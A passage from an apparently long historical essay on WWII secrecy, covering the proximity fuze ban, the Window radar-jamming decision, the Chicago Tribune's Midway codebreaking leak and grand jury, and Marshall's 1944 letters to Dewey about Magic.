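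The fuze also let ships engage more attackers at once. With time fuzes, a 5-inch gun needed a large and expensive control system that could predict exactly when the shell would reach its target. With proximity fuzes, crews could aim the same gun with the much simpler kind of sight used for light weapons. This shortened their response time in 1945, when they faced the heaviest suicide attacks. In the last seven and a half months of the war, ships fired nearly two-thirds of the navy's wartime total of these fuzes and shot down more than 200 aircraft with them.

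### Flying bombs over England

Germany began launching V-1 flying bombs at London in June 1944. They were small, fast and hard to hit, but they suited the fuze's security rules. If the guns stood on the coast and fired out over the Channel, duds would fall into the sea. A V-1 also had no crew to report how the shells had burst. The Combined Chiefs reluctantly agreed to use the fuze, and the British moved large numbers of guns to the coast.

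According to Naval Gazing, the coastal guns destroyed 17% of V-1s in June and 74% in late August. Howeth reports that they destroyed 24% of the V-1s they engaged in the first week and 79% in the last month. On the last day of large-scale attacks, only four of 104 bombs reached their target, although fighters and barrage balloons destroyed some of the others.

The fuze accounts for only part of the defenders' success, because they changed several things that summer. Besides moving the guns, they brought in radar that tracked targets automatically and computers that aimed the guns. The official British despatch on anti-aircraft defence, published in the Gazette, also describes an automatic fuze-setter for time-fuzed shells. Later versions raised the rate of fire of the main British heavy gun by more than 250%. The crews also had weeks of practice against bombs that flew straight and level.

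The naval results allow a rough estimate of the fuze's share of the improvement. If the guns first destroyed 17% of the bombs and each shell then became three times as effective, they should have destroyed about 43%. To reach 74%, they had to become about seven times as effective. On these assumptions, the other changes more than doubled the guns' effectiveness. The split is uncertain because the fuze may have helped more against a V-1 than against an aircraft that was dodging, but the fuze alone is unlikely to explain the whole rise.

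The fuze also surprised Allied gunners who did not know about it. Members of a British Home Guard battery, used to firing thousands of rounds for little result, watched an American gun shoot down four V-1s with eight shells. When they asked the American commander how his men had done it, he said that his crew came from Tennessee and were crack shots.

### Lifting the ban

While the ban lasted, the Americans built up a stock for use at what the Naval Historical Center calls "some future opportune" time. The army had asked for a million fuzes as early as September 1942, and a model small enough for field artillery was ready for production a year later. Factories had delivered almost two million fuzes of all types by the end of 1943 and were making 40,000 a day by the end of 1944. A large stock was valuable because the first use on land might start the Germans working on a response. With hundreds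 of thousands of shells, rather than a few hundred, an army could do great damage before they had one.

The Allies made their first exception on the Continent for Antwerp. After they captured the port, which they needed for supplies, the Germans turned their V-1s on it. The defenders had to fire over land, but most of their duds would fall on Allied-held ground. On 25 October 1944, according to Allen, the Combined Chiefs approved using the fuze over land. By the end of the war, the guns around Antwerp had used it to destroy more than 2,000 V-1s.

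Field artillery had to wait longer, because its duds would land among German troops. Naval Gazing writes that the Allies planned to release the fuze for general use on Christmas Day, since they judged the war was too near its end for Germany to respond. That judgment depended on how long the Germans would need to copy the fuze. If a specimen had let them do in one year what had taken the Americans more than two, a fuze recovered in January 1943 would have put copies in German guns in January 1944, in time for the heaviest bombing of the war, while one recovered in December 1944 would have given them copies in December 1945, seven months after they surrendered.

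On 16 December 1944 the Germans attacked through the Ardennes, starting the Battle of the Bulge. General Eisenhower formally asked for the fuze on 19 December, and two days later the Combined Chiefs removed all restrictions. Howeth instead says that the defence of Antwerp led to the end of the whole ban before the Ardennes attack. He probably merged two decisions, one in October for anti-aircraft guns and one in December for everything else. By Allen's and Naval Gazing's dates, the German offensive brought the full release forward by only four days.

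At least one unit apparently fired the new shells without waiting for permission. On the first morning of the offensive, German troops attacked a lightly armed American cavalry squadron near Monschau, and the squadron called for artillery support. Colonel Axelson, who commanded the 406th Artillery Group, had some of the shells but was not yet allowed to use them. Allen writes that Axelson decided the emergency outweighed the restriction, and that the attack collapsed when the shells began bursting over the Germans' heads.

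Ross, a veteran, recalls in *Proximity fuse use prior to the Bulge* that he saw the fuze even earlier, when an American tank destroyer fired at German pillboxes near Simmerath several weeks before the offensive. The shells all burst about 30 feet above the ground, about 600 yards away. When Ross asked the gunner how he set his fuzes so accurately, the gunner said that a magnet in the nose of the shell did it automatically.

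The story is plausible. The tank destroyer had a 90-millimetre gun, and the Americans were already using proximity fuzes in anti-aircraft guns of that calibre. At such short range a shell arrived in well under a second, so time fuzes would have been very hard to set for bursts at a regular height. Gunners could also bounce shells with delayed fuzes off the ground so that they burst in the air, but the heights were usually less regular, and the gunner's explanation would make no sense if the crew had used this method. The story rests on one man's memory, without a unit record of the ammunition. If Ross was right, a few crews were breaking the ban, or had permission that the general histories do not mention, before the Ardennes emergency gave anyone a reason for either.

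### Patton's claims and the army's history

General George Patton, whose Third Army fought on the southern side of the Bulge, said that "the funny fuze won the Battle of the Bulge for us". He also claimed that his artillery had killed 700 Germans with it near Echternach on the night of 25 December. Allen cites estimates that the fuze had killed as many as 2,000 Germans by 23 December, two days after its full release.

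The army's official history, reproduced in Sons of Liberty Museum's *Ardennes, Battle of the Bulge*, calls the postwar claims about the fuze's part in stopping the German advance "grossly exaggerated". The Americans had fuzes for about 210,000 rounds on the Continent that December, but most were for anti-aircraft guns. When the offensive began, only a few field artillery battalions had any, and very few had fired one. They used the fuze on only a few occasions before the Allied counterattack of 3 January, and by then the German advance had failed. These occasions were mostly at night or in bad weather, when observers could not see well enough to correct ordinary time-fuzed fire.

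Nobody can check the claimed death tolls against medical records. The official history describes American records of what caused wounds and deaths as "woefully inadequate" and says German records for the period do not exist. Prisoners repeatedly told the Americans that the bursts were demoralising, especially at night. Their accounts are good evidence that the fuze frightened soldiers, but they do not show how many it killed.

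The best measurements of the proximity fuze's effect on ground troops come from trials. A shell that bursts on the ground throws many of its fragments over the heads of men in trenches, while one that bursts above them sends fragments down into the trench. American testers exploded shells above boards and studied the marks to find the best burst height, which ranged from about 30 feet for smaller guns to just over 70 for the largest howitzers. According to Baxter, tests against targets in trenches indicated that the fuze could make long-range howitzer fire ten times as effective against troops. That gain depended on the enemy being in trenches, and no one measured it in battle.

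Secrecy had probably reduced the fuze's value in the Ardennes. The army had sent Colonel H. S. Morton to Europe to teach officers how to use it. He explained it to anyone who would listen and warned that it could explode near American observation aircraft, but he could not give gunners experience firing it in combat. Supply was also difficult during the battle. If the Allies had lifted the ban before the Normandy landings, their artillery could have used the fuze against dug-in troops for six more months. But the Germans might then have built a copy or a jammer while Allied bombers were still flying in strength.

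The Germans looked for specimens once the fuze was in use on land. An American intelligence report noted that German commanders were offering a reward for a surviving one. Invention & Technology records that they gathered fragments during the Battle of the Bulge but could not piece them together before the war ended. According to Naval Gazing, they never worked out which of several possible methods the fuze used, so they produced no countermeasure. This fits the planners' view that December 1944 was late enough to risk using the fuze on land, but it does not show what German engineers could have done with a good specimen and two years to work on it.

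The ban on use over land protected the fuze only from recovery on the battlefield. In the mid-1940s Julius Rosenberg, an American employed by a defence contractor, stole a working fuze and passed it to Soviet intelligence, though it was not the most valuable type, which was made for anti-aircraft shells.

### Window

Window was the British name for thin metallised strips that aircraft dropped to jam enemy radar. A strip reflects radio waves most strongly when it is about half a wavelength long. The German radars that directed guns and night fighters used wavelengths of roughly 50 to 60 centimetres, so strips of about 30 centimetres or less worked well against them. A falling bundle produced an echo like a bomber's, and thousands of bundles hid the real bombers among false echoes.

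Copying Window took almost no industrial skill. Anyone who found a strip in a field could measure it, see what it was for and cut more to suit the other side's radar. Unlike the fuze, whose secret lay in its manufacture, Window was almost entirely an idea, and the first large raid would reveal it by dropping strips across the countryside.

Britain and Germany each held back Window to hide it from the other, although both had already invented it. The British had tested it by 1942 but did not use it because their own radar was just as vulnerable, and they feared a new German bombing campaign against their cities. German engineers had tested the same device, which they called Düppel, but Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, restricted work on it for fear that the British would find out.

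By the summer of 1943 the British had less to fear from a German copy of Window. Germany had moved much of its bomber force to other fronts, while Bomber Command could send more than 700 aircraft to one city in a night. A device that hides bombers from radar helps the side with more bombers. The size of the Allied bomber force was therefore a good reason to use Window, although it was also the best reason to keep the fuze away from Germany. Churchill approved Window, and the bombers first dropped it over Hamburg on the night of 24 July.

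| Raid on Hamburg | Aircraft sent | Aircraft lost | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24–25 July 1943 | 791 | 12 | 1.5% |
| 27–28 July | 787 | 17 | 2.2% |
| 29–30 July | 777 | 28 | 3.6% |
| 2–3 August | 740 | 30 | 4.1% |

The British had lost about 6% of their aircraft in earlier raids on Hamburg. At that rate they would have lost about 47 on the first night instead of 12. Over the four raids they lost 2.8%, compared with 4.7% in the Ruhr campaign. The raids killed tens of thousands of people in the city.

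The advantage shrank quickly, although a violent storm caused some of the losses on the last night. German controllers stopped guiding each fighter to a single bomber. They expanded *Wilde Sau* ("wild boar"), in which single-seat fighters looked for bombers lit by searchlights and fires, and directed other fighters into the bomber stream. Engineers modified the ground radars to pick out moving aircraft among the drifting strips, and night fighters received a new radar with a longer wavelength that the existing strips barely affected. On 30 March 1944 Bomber Command lost 95 of the 795 aircraft it sent to Nuremberg, or 12%, its worst night of the war.

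Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, argued afterwards that using Window earlier in 1943 would have saved hundreds of aircraft and thousands of men. The Ruhr raids could account for savings on that scale. If Window had held losses there to 2.8%, the rate in the Hamburg raids, the British would have lost about 350 fewer aircraft, most with crews of seven.

That figure is probably too high. The Germans began to recover within weeks of the first Hamburg raid and would presumably have done the same in the spring. Window would then have given less protection later in the year, and higher losses over Hamburg and Berlin would have offset part of the gain over the Ruhr. Waiting also let the British use it when they had more bombers to protect. But Window might have lost its value at any time while the British held it back, since a German raid with Düppel could have revealed the idea first.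 The case for using it by the beginning of the Ruhr campaign is strong, because Germany already had too few bombers to gain much by copying it. It is weaker for 1942, because Bomber Command was much smaller and Britain's own radar was less ready.

The Germans retaliated by dropping Düppel over England from October 1943, including in a series of raids on London early in 1944, but they had few bombers and lost many of them. Their earlier secrecy had lost them the chance to strike first. It had also held back research on defending German radar against Düppel, because Göring had restricted work on it, and the operators at Hamburg had no countermeasure ready when their screens filled with false echoes.

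## Press and politics: the Chicago Tribune's Midway story and the 1944 election

The Allies could keep proximity fuzes out of enemy hands by forbidding gunners to fire them over land, but they had much less control over American newspapers and politicians. In June 1942 the *Chicago Tribune* came close to revealing that the US Navy was reading Japanese naval messages. In September 1944 General Marshall feared that a presidential candidate was about to reveal more. Officials could not easily explain why outsiders should keep quiet without telling them the secret.

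### The warning of Midway

On 5 May 1942 Japan's Imperial General Headquarters ordered Admiral Yamamoto to occupy Midway, an American atoll in the central Pacific, and several points in the Aleutian Islands. The preparations required a lot of radio traffic. According to a history of naval radio intelligence at ibiblio, American analysts could usually tell these messages from those about a separate operation against Port Moresby in New Guinea.

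By then Station Hypo, the navy's codebreaking unit at Pearl Harbor, could read parts of many JN-25 messages. The Japanese referred to their main target only as "AF". Commander Joseph Rochefort, who ran the unit, was confident that AF meant Midway, but some officers in Washington were not. The Americans therefore sent an order to Midway by undersea cable, which the Japanese could not intercept. The garrison was to report by radio, in plain English, that its freshwater plant had broken down. The codebreakers soon read a Japanese message saying that AF was short of water.

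This test carried very little risk, because a garrison might well report a broken water plant and the Japanese had no reason to connect the report with their code.

On 31 May, four days before the main battle, Admiral Nimitz sent his commanders an estimate of the approaching Japanese force. The estimate named all four carriers in the striking force, as Prados (2017) notes in a guide to the records of the *Tribune* case. Safford (2020) records in *The Inside Story of the Battle of Midway* that an American patrol aircraft made the first contact on the morning of 3 June. American carrier aircraft then sank all four Japanese carriers, while the Americans lost one of their own. Safford quotes a secret bulletin in which the navy credited "remarkable intelligence work" and doubted that the Japanese had known where the American carriers were until those ships broke radio silence.

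The Americans now needed another explanation for having their carriers in the right place. *The Soldier-Statesman in the Secret World* (Robarge 2023), a study of Marshall's dealings with intelligence, reports that on 6 June Marshall advised Admiral King to attribute the battle to normal alertness. King doubted that official announcements would convince the Japanese and thought the navy should plant explanations in the press as journalists' own guesses. The next day Marshall drafted a question for a reporter and an answer for King, who followed it closely at a press conference that day. King said that after the Battle of the Coral Sea in May the Japanese were bound to strike somewhere, and that "almost anybody could see" from a map that Midway was a likely place.

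This was sensible cover for knowing where the Japanese would attack, but it did not explain how the navy could have known which ships were coming, and the *Tribune* had printed a list of them that morning.

### From a transport ship to the front page

The story appeared on Sunday 7 June under the headline "Navy Had Word of Jap Plan to Strike at Sea". It cited reliable sources in naval intelligence and divided the Japanese ships into a striking force, a support force and an occupation force. The *New York Daily News*, the *Washington Times-Herald* and the *San Francisco Chronicle* printed it too.

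Because the *Tribune* had given the story a Washington dateline, King's staff first suspected the Office of Naval Intelligence. Commander Arthur McCollum, who ran its Far Eastern section, cleared the office by comparing spellings, as Elliot Carlson recounts in a HistoryNet article. McCollum had a raw copy of Nimitz's dispatch that still contained transmission errors, and the newspaper had misspelled the same ships' names in the same way. The Navy Department had corrected its own file copies, so the reporter must have seen a copy received elsewhere.

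Investigators traced the story to the *Barnett*, a transport carrying 1,251 survivors of the aircraft carrier *Lexington*, which had sunk after the Battle of the Coral Sea. Stanley Johnston, a *Tribune* war correspondent, was also aboard. He had helped rescue wounded sailors from the *Lexington* and become popular with its officers.

Nimitz had not addressed his dispatch to the *Barnett*, whose crew did not normally decode such messages. But Commander Morton Seligman, the *Lexington*'s second-in-command, wanted to follow the war and arranged for his own radio officers to decode them. A courier was supposed to show each message to Seligman and four other officers, collect their initials and return it to a safe without letting it out of his sight.

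Seligman, however, was sharing his suite with Johnston, and other officers came in every day for coffee and news. On 31 May one of them heard Seligman read aloud from Nimitz's dispatch. That evening several officers saw a summary of it on his table, pencilled on blue-lined scratch paper. An officer who was not cleared to see dispatches read it and passed it to one who was. Seligman had injuries from the battle and later said he did not remember the message, although his initials were on it.

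Johnston's account of what he saw kept changing. On 8 June he told a group of admirals in Washington that he had worked out the list from his own knowledge and *Jane's Fighting Ships*, a standard reference book. That afternoon he admitted that he had found a list while clearing his desk on the *Barnett*. He wrote in a memorandum for his employers, "I copied the names off the list." In August he told jurors that he had noted down only a few names he did not know how to spell, and had deduced the rest of the fleet from what Japan had left after the Coral Sea. His testimony is preserved in the National Security Archive's *In re Investigation of Chicago Tribune* (1942). The copied errors and the three matching groups make this later account very hard to believe.

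Johnston's colleagues at the *Tribune* added the story's most revealing details. He was in the newsroom on the night of 6 June when Nimitz announced the victory, and he showed his notes to the managing editor, Loy Maloney. Another journalist, Wayne Thomis, turned them into a story and attributed the information to naval intelligence. Maloney added the false Washington dateline. According to Johnston, Thomis asked him how the navy could have known that the Japanese were coming, and he answered that American submarines watched Japanese harbours and reported what they saw. If so, the staff left out a harmless explanation for the navy's knowledge and printed only the attribution to naval intelligence, which accidentally hinted at the codebreaking.

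The secret was in a message meant for a few commanders, but a ship that should not have decoded it did. The secret then reached a cabin full of officers, a reporter and four newspapers, without any enemy spying or codebreaking. The later rules on Ultra in Europe would have barred most of these people from seeing the message.

### The case against the *Tribune*

President Roosevelt and the *Tribune*'s publisher, Robert McCormick, were old enemies. The paper had published a secret American war plan three days before Pearl Harbor, and the government had wanted to prosecute it. Frank Knox, the Secretary of the Navy, also owned a rival Chicago newspaper. On 9 June he asked the Attorney General, Francis Biddle, for immediate indictments under the Espionage Act of 1917. The government had never before tried to use the act against a major newspaper for publishing secrets.

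Biddle gave the case to William D. Mitchell, who had been Attorney General under Herbert Hoover, a Republican. Biddle may have hoped the choice would make the prosecution look less political. Mitchell soon found serious problems with the case.

The censorship rules did not clearly forbid the story. The Office of Censorship, a civilian agency, issued a voluntary code for newspapers. According to Mitchell's notes, the *Tribune* argued that the code covered enemy ships only if they were in or near American waters. The FBI's *Newspaper Story Carried in Chicago Tribune and Other Papers Concerning Midway Battle* (1942) records that the official in charge of press censorship accepted that this was a "borderline case" and took no action. His office was already amending the clause on ships, and the new version took effect on 22 June.

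War correspondents came under stricter naval censorship only after they signed an agreement to submit everything they wrote. Officers in Hawaii first reported that Johnston had signed it, then admitted that he had signed only a release for injuries. The censorship official believed Johnston was the only correspondent who had gone to sea without signing the full agreement. The *Lexington*'s captain had told Johnston to submit his articles but could not recall the exact words he had used.

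The Espionage Act also fit the case poorly. Knox had chosen a clause that, by Carlson's reading, did not require proof that Johnston meant to do harm. But Mitchell thought intent would be central to the case, and he privately told Maloney that the paper had simply been "crazy to publish" a scoop. The act punished people for passing on secret documents, but Johnston had copied a pencilled note that nobody had marked secret, and the government could not show that Maloney knew it came from a document. Mitchell also thought that by accrediting Johnston, the navy might have implicitly allowed him to report what he learned aboard its ships.

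In mid-July Mitchell told Biddle and Knox that a prosecution would be a mistake, even though he thought Johnston and Maloney were lying. He cited legal problems and warned that a trial would expose the codebreaking, and that jurors might blame the navy's careless handling of messages as much as the newspaper. Another senior Justice Department official agreed that the grounds were "too tenuous". Knox still wanted to prosecute, and on 7 August Biddle announced that a grand jury in Chicago would hear the case.

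Mitchell called twelve witnesses, seven naval officers and five journalists. He was also counting on naval codebreakers, whom Knox had promised to send, to explain why the story was dangerous, but King refused to let them testify. The jurors therefore had to decide whether to indict journalists without being told what secret the story had revealed. On 19 August they refused to indict anyone.

Grand juries do not explain their decisions, so nobody can be sure why this one refused to indict. Carlson blames the lack of testimony from the codebreakers. Prados also points to the weak legal case and the navy's own mistakes, which could have been enough to prevent an indictment even if the codebreakers had testified. Jurors did hear that Johnston had saved lives and that officers of the *Lexington* had passed the secret around.

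### Punishing a leak confirms it

To convict the *Tribune*, the government would have had to show that its story revealed something important, namely that the navy could read JN-25. Proving this in open court would have told Japan what the newspaper had only hinted at. A grand jury sits in private, but an indictment would have led to a public trial. If the government said nothing, however, others might conclude that they could print secrets without being punished.

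A prosecution is evidence that the code has been broken, even if nobody testifies about codes. Suppose a Japanese officer who thinks there is a 5% chance that the Americans have broken JN-25 reads the *Tribune* story. American newspapers might boast about naval intelligence even if the code was secure, so he considers the story only twice as likely if the code has been broken. His estimate rises to about 10%. He then learns that the government is trying to send the journalists to prison. If he considers this ten times as likely when the code has been broken as when it has not, his estimate rises to just over 50%.

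King was furious when he first read the story and joined the search for its source, but by August he thought that the expert witnesses would do more harm than good. Knox later told Mitchell that the navy had "just again successfully broken the Japanese code" and was using it in current operations. That was a good reason to withhold the witnesses and, as Mitchell had pointed out a month earlier, not to have convened the grand jury.

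Marshall faced the same problem in 1943, after hearing that Major General Alexander Patch had talked at a Washington luncheon about the interception of Admiral Yamamoto. Patch replied that the story was common knowledge in the South Pacific and that he had not realised it was still secret. Marshall wrote to King that disciplining such a senior officer would cause publicity and "make matters worse", but that without publicity the punishment would not deter anyone else. He added, "I am puzzled as to the course to follow." Robarge finds no sign that Marshall punished Patch, who later commanded an army in France.

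The navy found ways to punish people for the Midway leak without having to prove anything in public. It took away Johnston's press credentials, so he never reported from a combat zone again, and King blocked the medal that Nimitz had endorsed for him. King also told Nimitz that he was putting Seligman's career in "escrow". Seligman never returned to combat, though his injuries may have been the main reason. These punishments would have deterred officers who heard about Seligman, but probably not newspaper editors, who had just seen the *Tribune* win.

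### What the public heard

By August many people outside the government had worked out what the case was about. *Time* reported that Washington journalists had known of it for weeks and that "scores of people" in the city had a good idea what the secret was. It also observed that the *Tribune* could hardly have harmed the country by telling the Japanese where their own ships were, from which readers could infer that the government was protecting something else.

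The *Tribune* said in its defense that Johnston had used his own expertise and that the reference to naval intelligence was an assumption. This defense made the story less dangerous because it gave the Japanese an innocent explanation. The rival *Chicago Sun* joked that the *Tribune* "finds the horn of fakery less sharp than the horn of espionage". McCormick told readers that the government was persecuting him, and officials could not answer without explaining the damage.

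Two people who were angry with the *Tribune* spread the secret further. Walter Winchell, one of the country's best-known radio commentators, condemned the leak in two broadcasts and told his audience what it was. This account comes from Vic Socotra's *None Dare Call It*, a blog post based on the memoirs of Nimitz's intelligence officer, Edwin Layton. After the grand jury's decision, Representative Elmer Holland told the House of Representatives that the Japanese had learned from the story that the US Navy knew their naval code. Dominion's *Enemy's Lost Code* (1942) reported the speech to readers in New Zealand on 3 September.

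| 1942 | Public statement | What it suggested to Japan |
|---|---|---|
| 7 June | The *Tribune* prints its story | The navy knew the plan and the ships in advance |
| 7 June | King holds his press conference | The navy had guessed the target from a map |
| By early August | Winchell condemns the leak in two broadcasts | The story had exposed a secret source |
| 7 August | Biddle announces the grand jury | The government took the story seriously |
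| About 1 September | Holland speaks in the House | The navy had been reading Japan's naval code |

The government could not have prosecuted Holland for the speech, because the Constitution protects what members of Congress say in debate. He meant to defend the codebreakers, but he said openly that the Navy had broken a Japanese code, which the *Tribune* had not stated.

### Whether Japan noticed

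Holland also said that Japan had changed its naval code three days after the story appeared, but he was apparently wrong about the timing. The change that worried American codebreakers came in mid-August, about ten weeks after the story.

That change is weak evidence that Japan had noticed the leak, because its navy replaced parts of JN-25 so often. The changes of 1940 and 1941, also described in *Breaking of JN-25* (Oleson, 2021), came before the *Tribune* story. According to Carlson, the Japanese entered the war with the version the Americans called JN-25(B) and ended it with JN-25(P). If the Americans used every letter in between, Japan introduced 14 new versions in less than four years, or about one every three months. At that rate, a change in any given ten weeks was at least as likely as not.

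The Japanese navy's later conduct is better evidence of what it believed. A navy that thought its enemy could break JN-25 would have replaced the whole system, but the Japanese kept using codebooks and additives of the same kind until the end of the war. In April 1943 they sent Yamamoto's travel plans in JN-25. Someone in Tokyo may still have had a milder suspicion, perhaps that the Americans had captured a codebook, and brought forward the next edition because of it. German investigators who suspected captured keys had reacted in much the same way. The August change fits that explanation as well as it fits a routine replacement.

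The FBI investigated whether Japanese people in the United States could have taken the news home. A ship carrying Japanese diplomats and others left New York on 18 June under an exchange agreement. The embassy staff had seen only the *New York Times*, which had not printed the story, and the staff of the Honolulu consulate had seen no newspapers. But about 500 other passengers had come from camps or been at liberty, and the FBI admitted that those at liberty could have read anything.

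The ship left before Winchell's broadcasts had attracted much attention and long before Holland's speech, but news could also reach Japan through neutral countries. Neither Carlson nor Prados cites a Japanese document showing that anyone in authority read the story. The story probably did little or no damage, though that was largely luck. The attempt to prosecute the *Tribune* kept the subject in the news for three months.

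The records of the case stayed closed for more than seventy years. Carlson asked a court to open them, with the support of several historical organisations and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which described its part in *Reporters Committee leads effort to unseal grand jury testimony*. The Justice Department no longer claimed that the records contained anything dangerous to national security. It argued only that the court had no power to release them, and it lost on appeal in 2016.

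### Marshall's letters to Dewey

In 1944 Roosevelt ran for a fourth term against Thomas Dewey, the Republican governor of New York. Republicans wanted to know why the Japanese had surprised the fleet at Pearl Harbor, and some had learned that Washington was reading Japan's diplomatic messages at the time of the attack. Greaves says in *Pearl Harbor* that the research director of the Republican National Committee heard this during the campaign. Marshall believed that someone in the armed forces had told Dewey about the codebreaking and that Dewey meant to use the information, according to a memorandum by Roosevelt's adviser Harry Hopkins quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Memo reveals how much FDR 'hated' foe Thomas Dewey*.

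Marshall wanted to stop Dewey, but a meeting between the head of the army and the opposition candidate would have attracted reporters, so he wrote a letter dated 25 September instead. He sent it with Colonel Carter Clarke, who was responsible for the most secret army and navy documents. Clarke travelled to Tulsa, Oklahoma, in civilian clothes to deliver it.

In the NSA's copy of the letter (1944), Marshall begins by asking Dewey either to promise to keep its contents secret or to stop reading and return it. Dewey stopped when he noticed the word "cryptograph" farther down the page. According to another HistoryNet article, he told Clarke he already knew that the Americans had been reading Japanese codes before Pearl Harbor and that at least two of these codes were still in use. He did not want his "lips sealed" about things he already knew or might learn from someone else.

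This objection was reasonable, because if Dewey had made the promise and later used information from his own sources, he could not easily have proved that it did not come from Marshall. Dewey also did not believe Marshall would approach an opposition candidate on his own initiative, and said he was confident Roosevelt was behind the approach.

Marshall met both objections in a second letter, dated 27 September. Dewey could now read it if he agreed to keep secret only what he did not already know or later learn from another source. Marshall also gave his word that neither Roosevelt nor the Secretary of War knew about the letters. He said the only others who knew were King, seven officers responsible for the security of military communications, and the secretary who had typed the letters.

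Clarke took the letter to Dewey in Albany, where Elliott Bell, a New York state official and one of Dewey's advisers, insisted on reading it too. Dewey telephoned Marshall, who agreed to let Bell see it. Bell then told Clarke that he already knew from a first-hand source that intercepted messages had made the victory at Midway possible. Two years after the *Tribune* story, the secret was evidently circulating among politicians.

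Marshall mainly argued that the codes involved in the Pearl Harbor affair were still producing intelligence. The Allies' chief source on Hitler's intentions in Europe was Hiroshi Oshima, the Japanese ambassador in Berlin, who reported his conversations with Hitler to Tokyo in a cipher the Americans could read. Marshall added that decrypts had let the Americans concentrate their ships at Midway when they would otherwise have been about 3,000 miles away. Decrypts also gave submarines the routes and sailing dates of Japanese convoys. He wrote that all this could be "wiped out almost in an instant" if the enemy became suspicious.

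Marshall gave one example of such a loss. Officers of the Office of Strategic Services, an American intelligence agency, had secretly searched the Japanese embassy in Portugal without telling the codebreakers. Japan then changed its military attaché code worldwide, and more than a year later the Americans still could not read the new one. Marshall also mentioned a recent speech in Congress by Representative Harness that would clearly suggest to the Japanese that the Americans had been reading their codes.

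The Portuguese case supports Marshall's fear better than the speech in Congress does. News of a burglary at an embassy would quickly reach the people responsible for Japan's codes, who might never see a remark in Congress. A speech by a presidential candidate would have been more likely to alert them than the remark, but less likely than the burglary. Newspapers around the world would have carried it, and the Japanese could not have dismissed Dewey as easily as an anonymous reporter.

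Dewey kept silent on the matter for the rest of the campaign. Hopkins told Roosevelt about the letters shortly before the election, and Roosevelt never reproached Marshall for them. Dewey later offered, through the army's head of intelligence, to help quiet debate about Pearl Harbor while the war lasted, but Marshall refused to ask him for anything more. After Roosevelt's funeral in April 1945, Marshall took Dewey to the War Department and showed him the latest Magic.

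### A justified request, or a shield for officials?

On one view, Marshall acted properly. The danger was specific, the war was continuing, and the Allies were using the decrypts every day. He had no power to order Dewey to keep quiet and did not threaten him. He told a political opponent enough of the secret to judge the request for himself, even though Dewey might have used it. The *Tribune* case also suggests that this was a better method than prosecution. Marshall privately persuaded the one person he needed to, before anything appeared in print, so there was no public punishment to draw attention to the secret.

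The opposing view is that secrecy protected the officials whose conduct was in dispute. Phyllis Schlafly's *New Truths About Old Elections* argues that voters never heard about the biggest issue of the 1944 election. Schlafly, a conservative activist, claims that Roosevelt failed to act on advance warning of the attack on Pearl Harbor, but the decrypts do not show that he had such a warning. Even voters who did not believe in a plot could still have cared that Washington had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages and had sent little of their contents to its commanders in Hawaii.

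The Roberts Commission, the first official inquiry into Pearl Harbor, reported in January 1942 and blamed the Hawaii commanders, not senior officials in Washington. Marshall acknowledged to Dewey that the government had removed every reference to Magic from the commission's report, which therefore "necessarily appeared incomplete". Removing them was necessary to protect the source, but it also denied the public the best evidence of what Washington knew.

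Marshall had a personal stake in the matter, because while he was writing to Dewey, an army board was examining his own actions before the attack on Pearl Harbor. The board later criticised him sharply for failing to send important information to Hawaii promptly and for not knowing how well prepared the forces there were. According to Stimson's diary, Roosevelt called the board's report "wicked" and ordered it sealed until after the war. Robarge dates the report's delivery to early November 1944, so voters would have had little or no time to consider it even if Roosevelt had published it.

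The letters also contained a defence of Washington that Dewey could not check. Marshall wrote that the diplomatic decrypts had made no reference to Japanese intentions toward Hawaii until a final message, which the Americans had not read until 8 December. But by 9 October 1941 they had translated Tokyo's request for reports on the warships in each part of Pearl Harbor. The request arguably showed interest in the harbour and not an intention to attack it, though Dewey might have argued the opposite if he had known about it. Marshall later testified that he had "no recollection" of seeing the request, and nothing shows that he deliberately misled Dewey.

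Robarge quotes a biographer of Marshall who thinks the election might have turned out differently if Dewey had known about this message and pursued it. That is possible but unlikely, because Roosevelt won by about 53% to 46%, and nearly 4% of all voters would have had to switch from Roosevelt to Dewey to produce a tie. Revealing a military secret while American soldiers were fighting might instead have turned some voters against Dewey.

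What the Allies stood to lose justified Marshall's request to Dewey, but the request also helped Roosevelt and the officials who had served him in 1941. The arrangement would have been fairer if someone outside the administration had been able to read the decrypts and tell Dewey whether Marshall's summary was accurate. Instead, Dewey had to rely on Marshall, whose own record was under investigation.

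### Magic becomes public

The secret came out soon after Japan surrendered. On 29 August 1945 President Truman released the army and navy boards' reports. John T. Flynn, who had been writing since 1944 that Roosevelt was to blame for the disaster, complained in *The Final Secret of Pearl Harbor* (1945) that the boards had filed them nine months earlier. In September a *Life* article, summarised in Time's *Military Security*, reported that Washington had known from decrypts, hours before the attack, that Japan was breaking off negotiations. It argued that officials should have expected a surprise attack somewhere in the Pacific.

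Congress then opened its own inquiry, with Marshall as a main witness. On 7 December 1945 the chairman announced that the letters to Dewey would go into the record, according to a newspaper report reposted in TimeGhost's *Marshall questioned on Pearl Harbor final warning delay* (1945). Marshall objected, but the committee voted to release the letters and he had to read them into the record, after which newspapers published them widely. Voters could now compare what Washington had read in 1941 with what it had told Hawaii, but Roosevelt had been dead for eight months and the next presidential election was three years away.

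The letters also revealed something about Ultra. In NSA's extract from the printed hearings, Marshall tells Dewey that the Americans could read "other codes, German as well as Japanese", and that the matter involved Britain's most secret sources. Nearly thirty years before *The Ultra Secret* appeared, anyone who read the published record could learn that the Allies had broken at least some German codes.

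## Sharing secrets with allies

When Marshall asked Dewey to keep quiet in 1944, he was protecting British secrets as well as American ones. By then each country relied on decrypts the other produced, and a leak in either could have ended the supply for both.

An ally can provide codebreakers and factories that the owner of a secret lacks, and listening stations in places the owner cannot reach. Sharing one secret may also build enough trust to share others. But more people then know the secret, the ally may transmit it in a cipher the enemy can read, and another government gains a say in how to use it.

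### Giving without a bargain

The Poles had little to lose when they shared their work on Enigma with the British in July 1939. They could no longer afford to search for the daily settings, and Germany invaded Poland five weeks later. The British had the money and the engineers to continue the work.

Accounts differ on how the Polish work on Enigma reached Britain. Brigadier Tiltman told USCIB that it came through the French, while the encyclopedia entry *Boniface (cover name)* says that Alastair Denniston, the head of Bletchley Park, travelled secretly to Poland on the eve of the war. Both are probably right, since Denniston met the Poles near Warsaw and a French officer later brought a Polish-built Enigma to London.

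The Poles also gave up control of what they had shared. When Rejewski and Zygalski escaped to Britain in 1943, the British put them to work on lesser ciphers and kept them away from Enigma.

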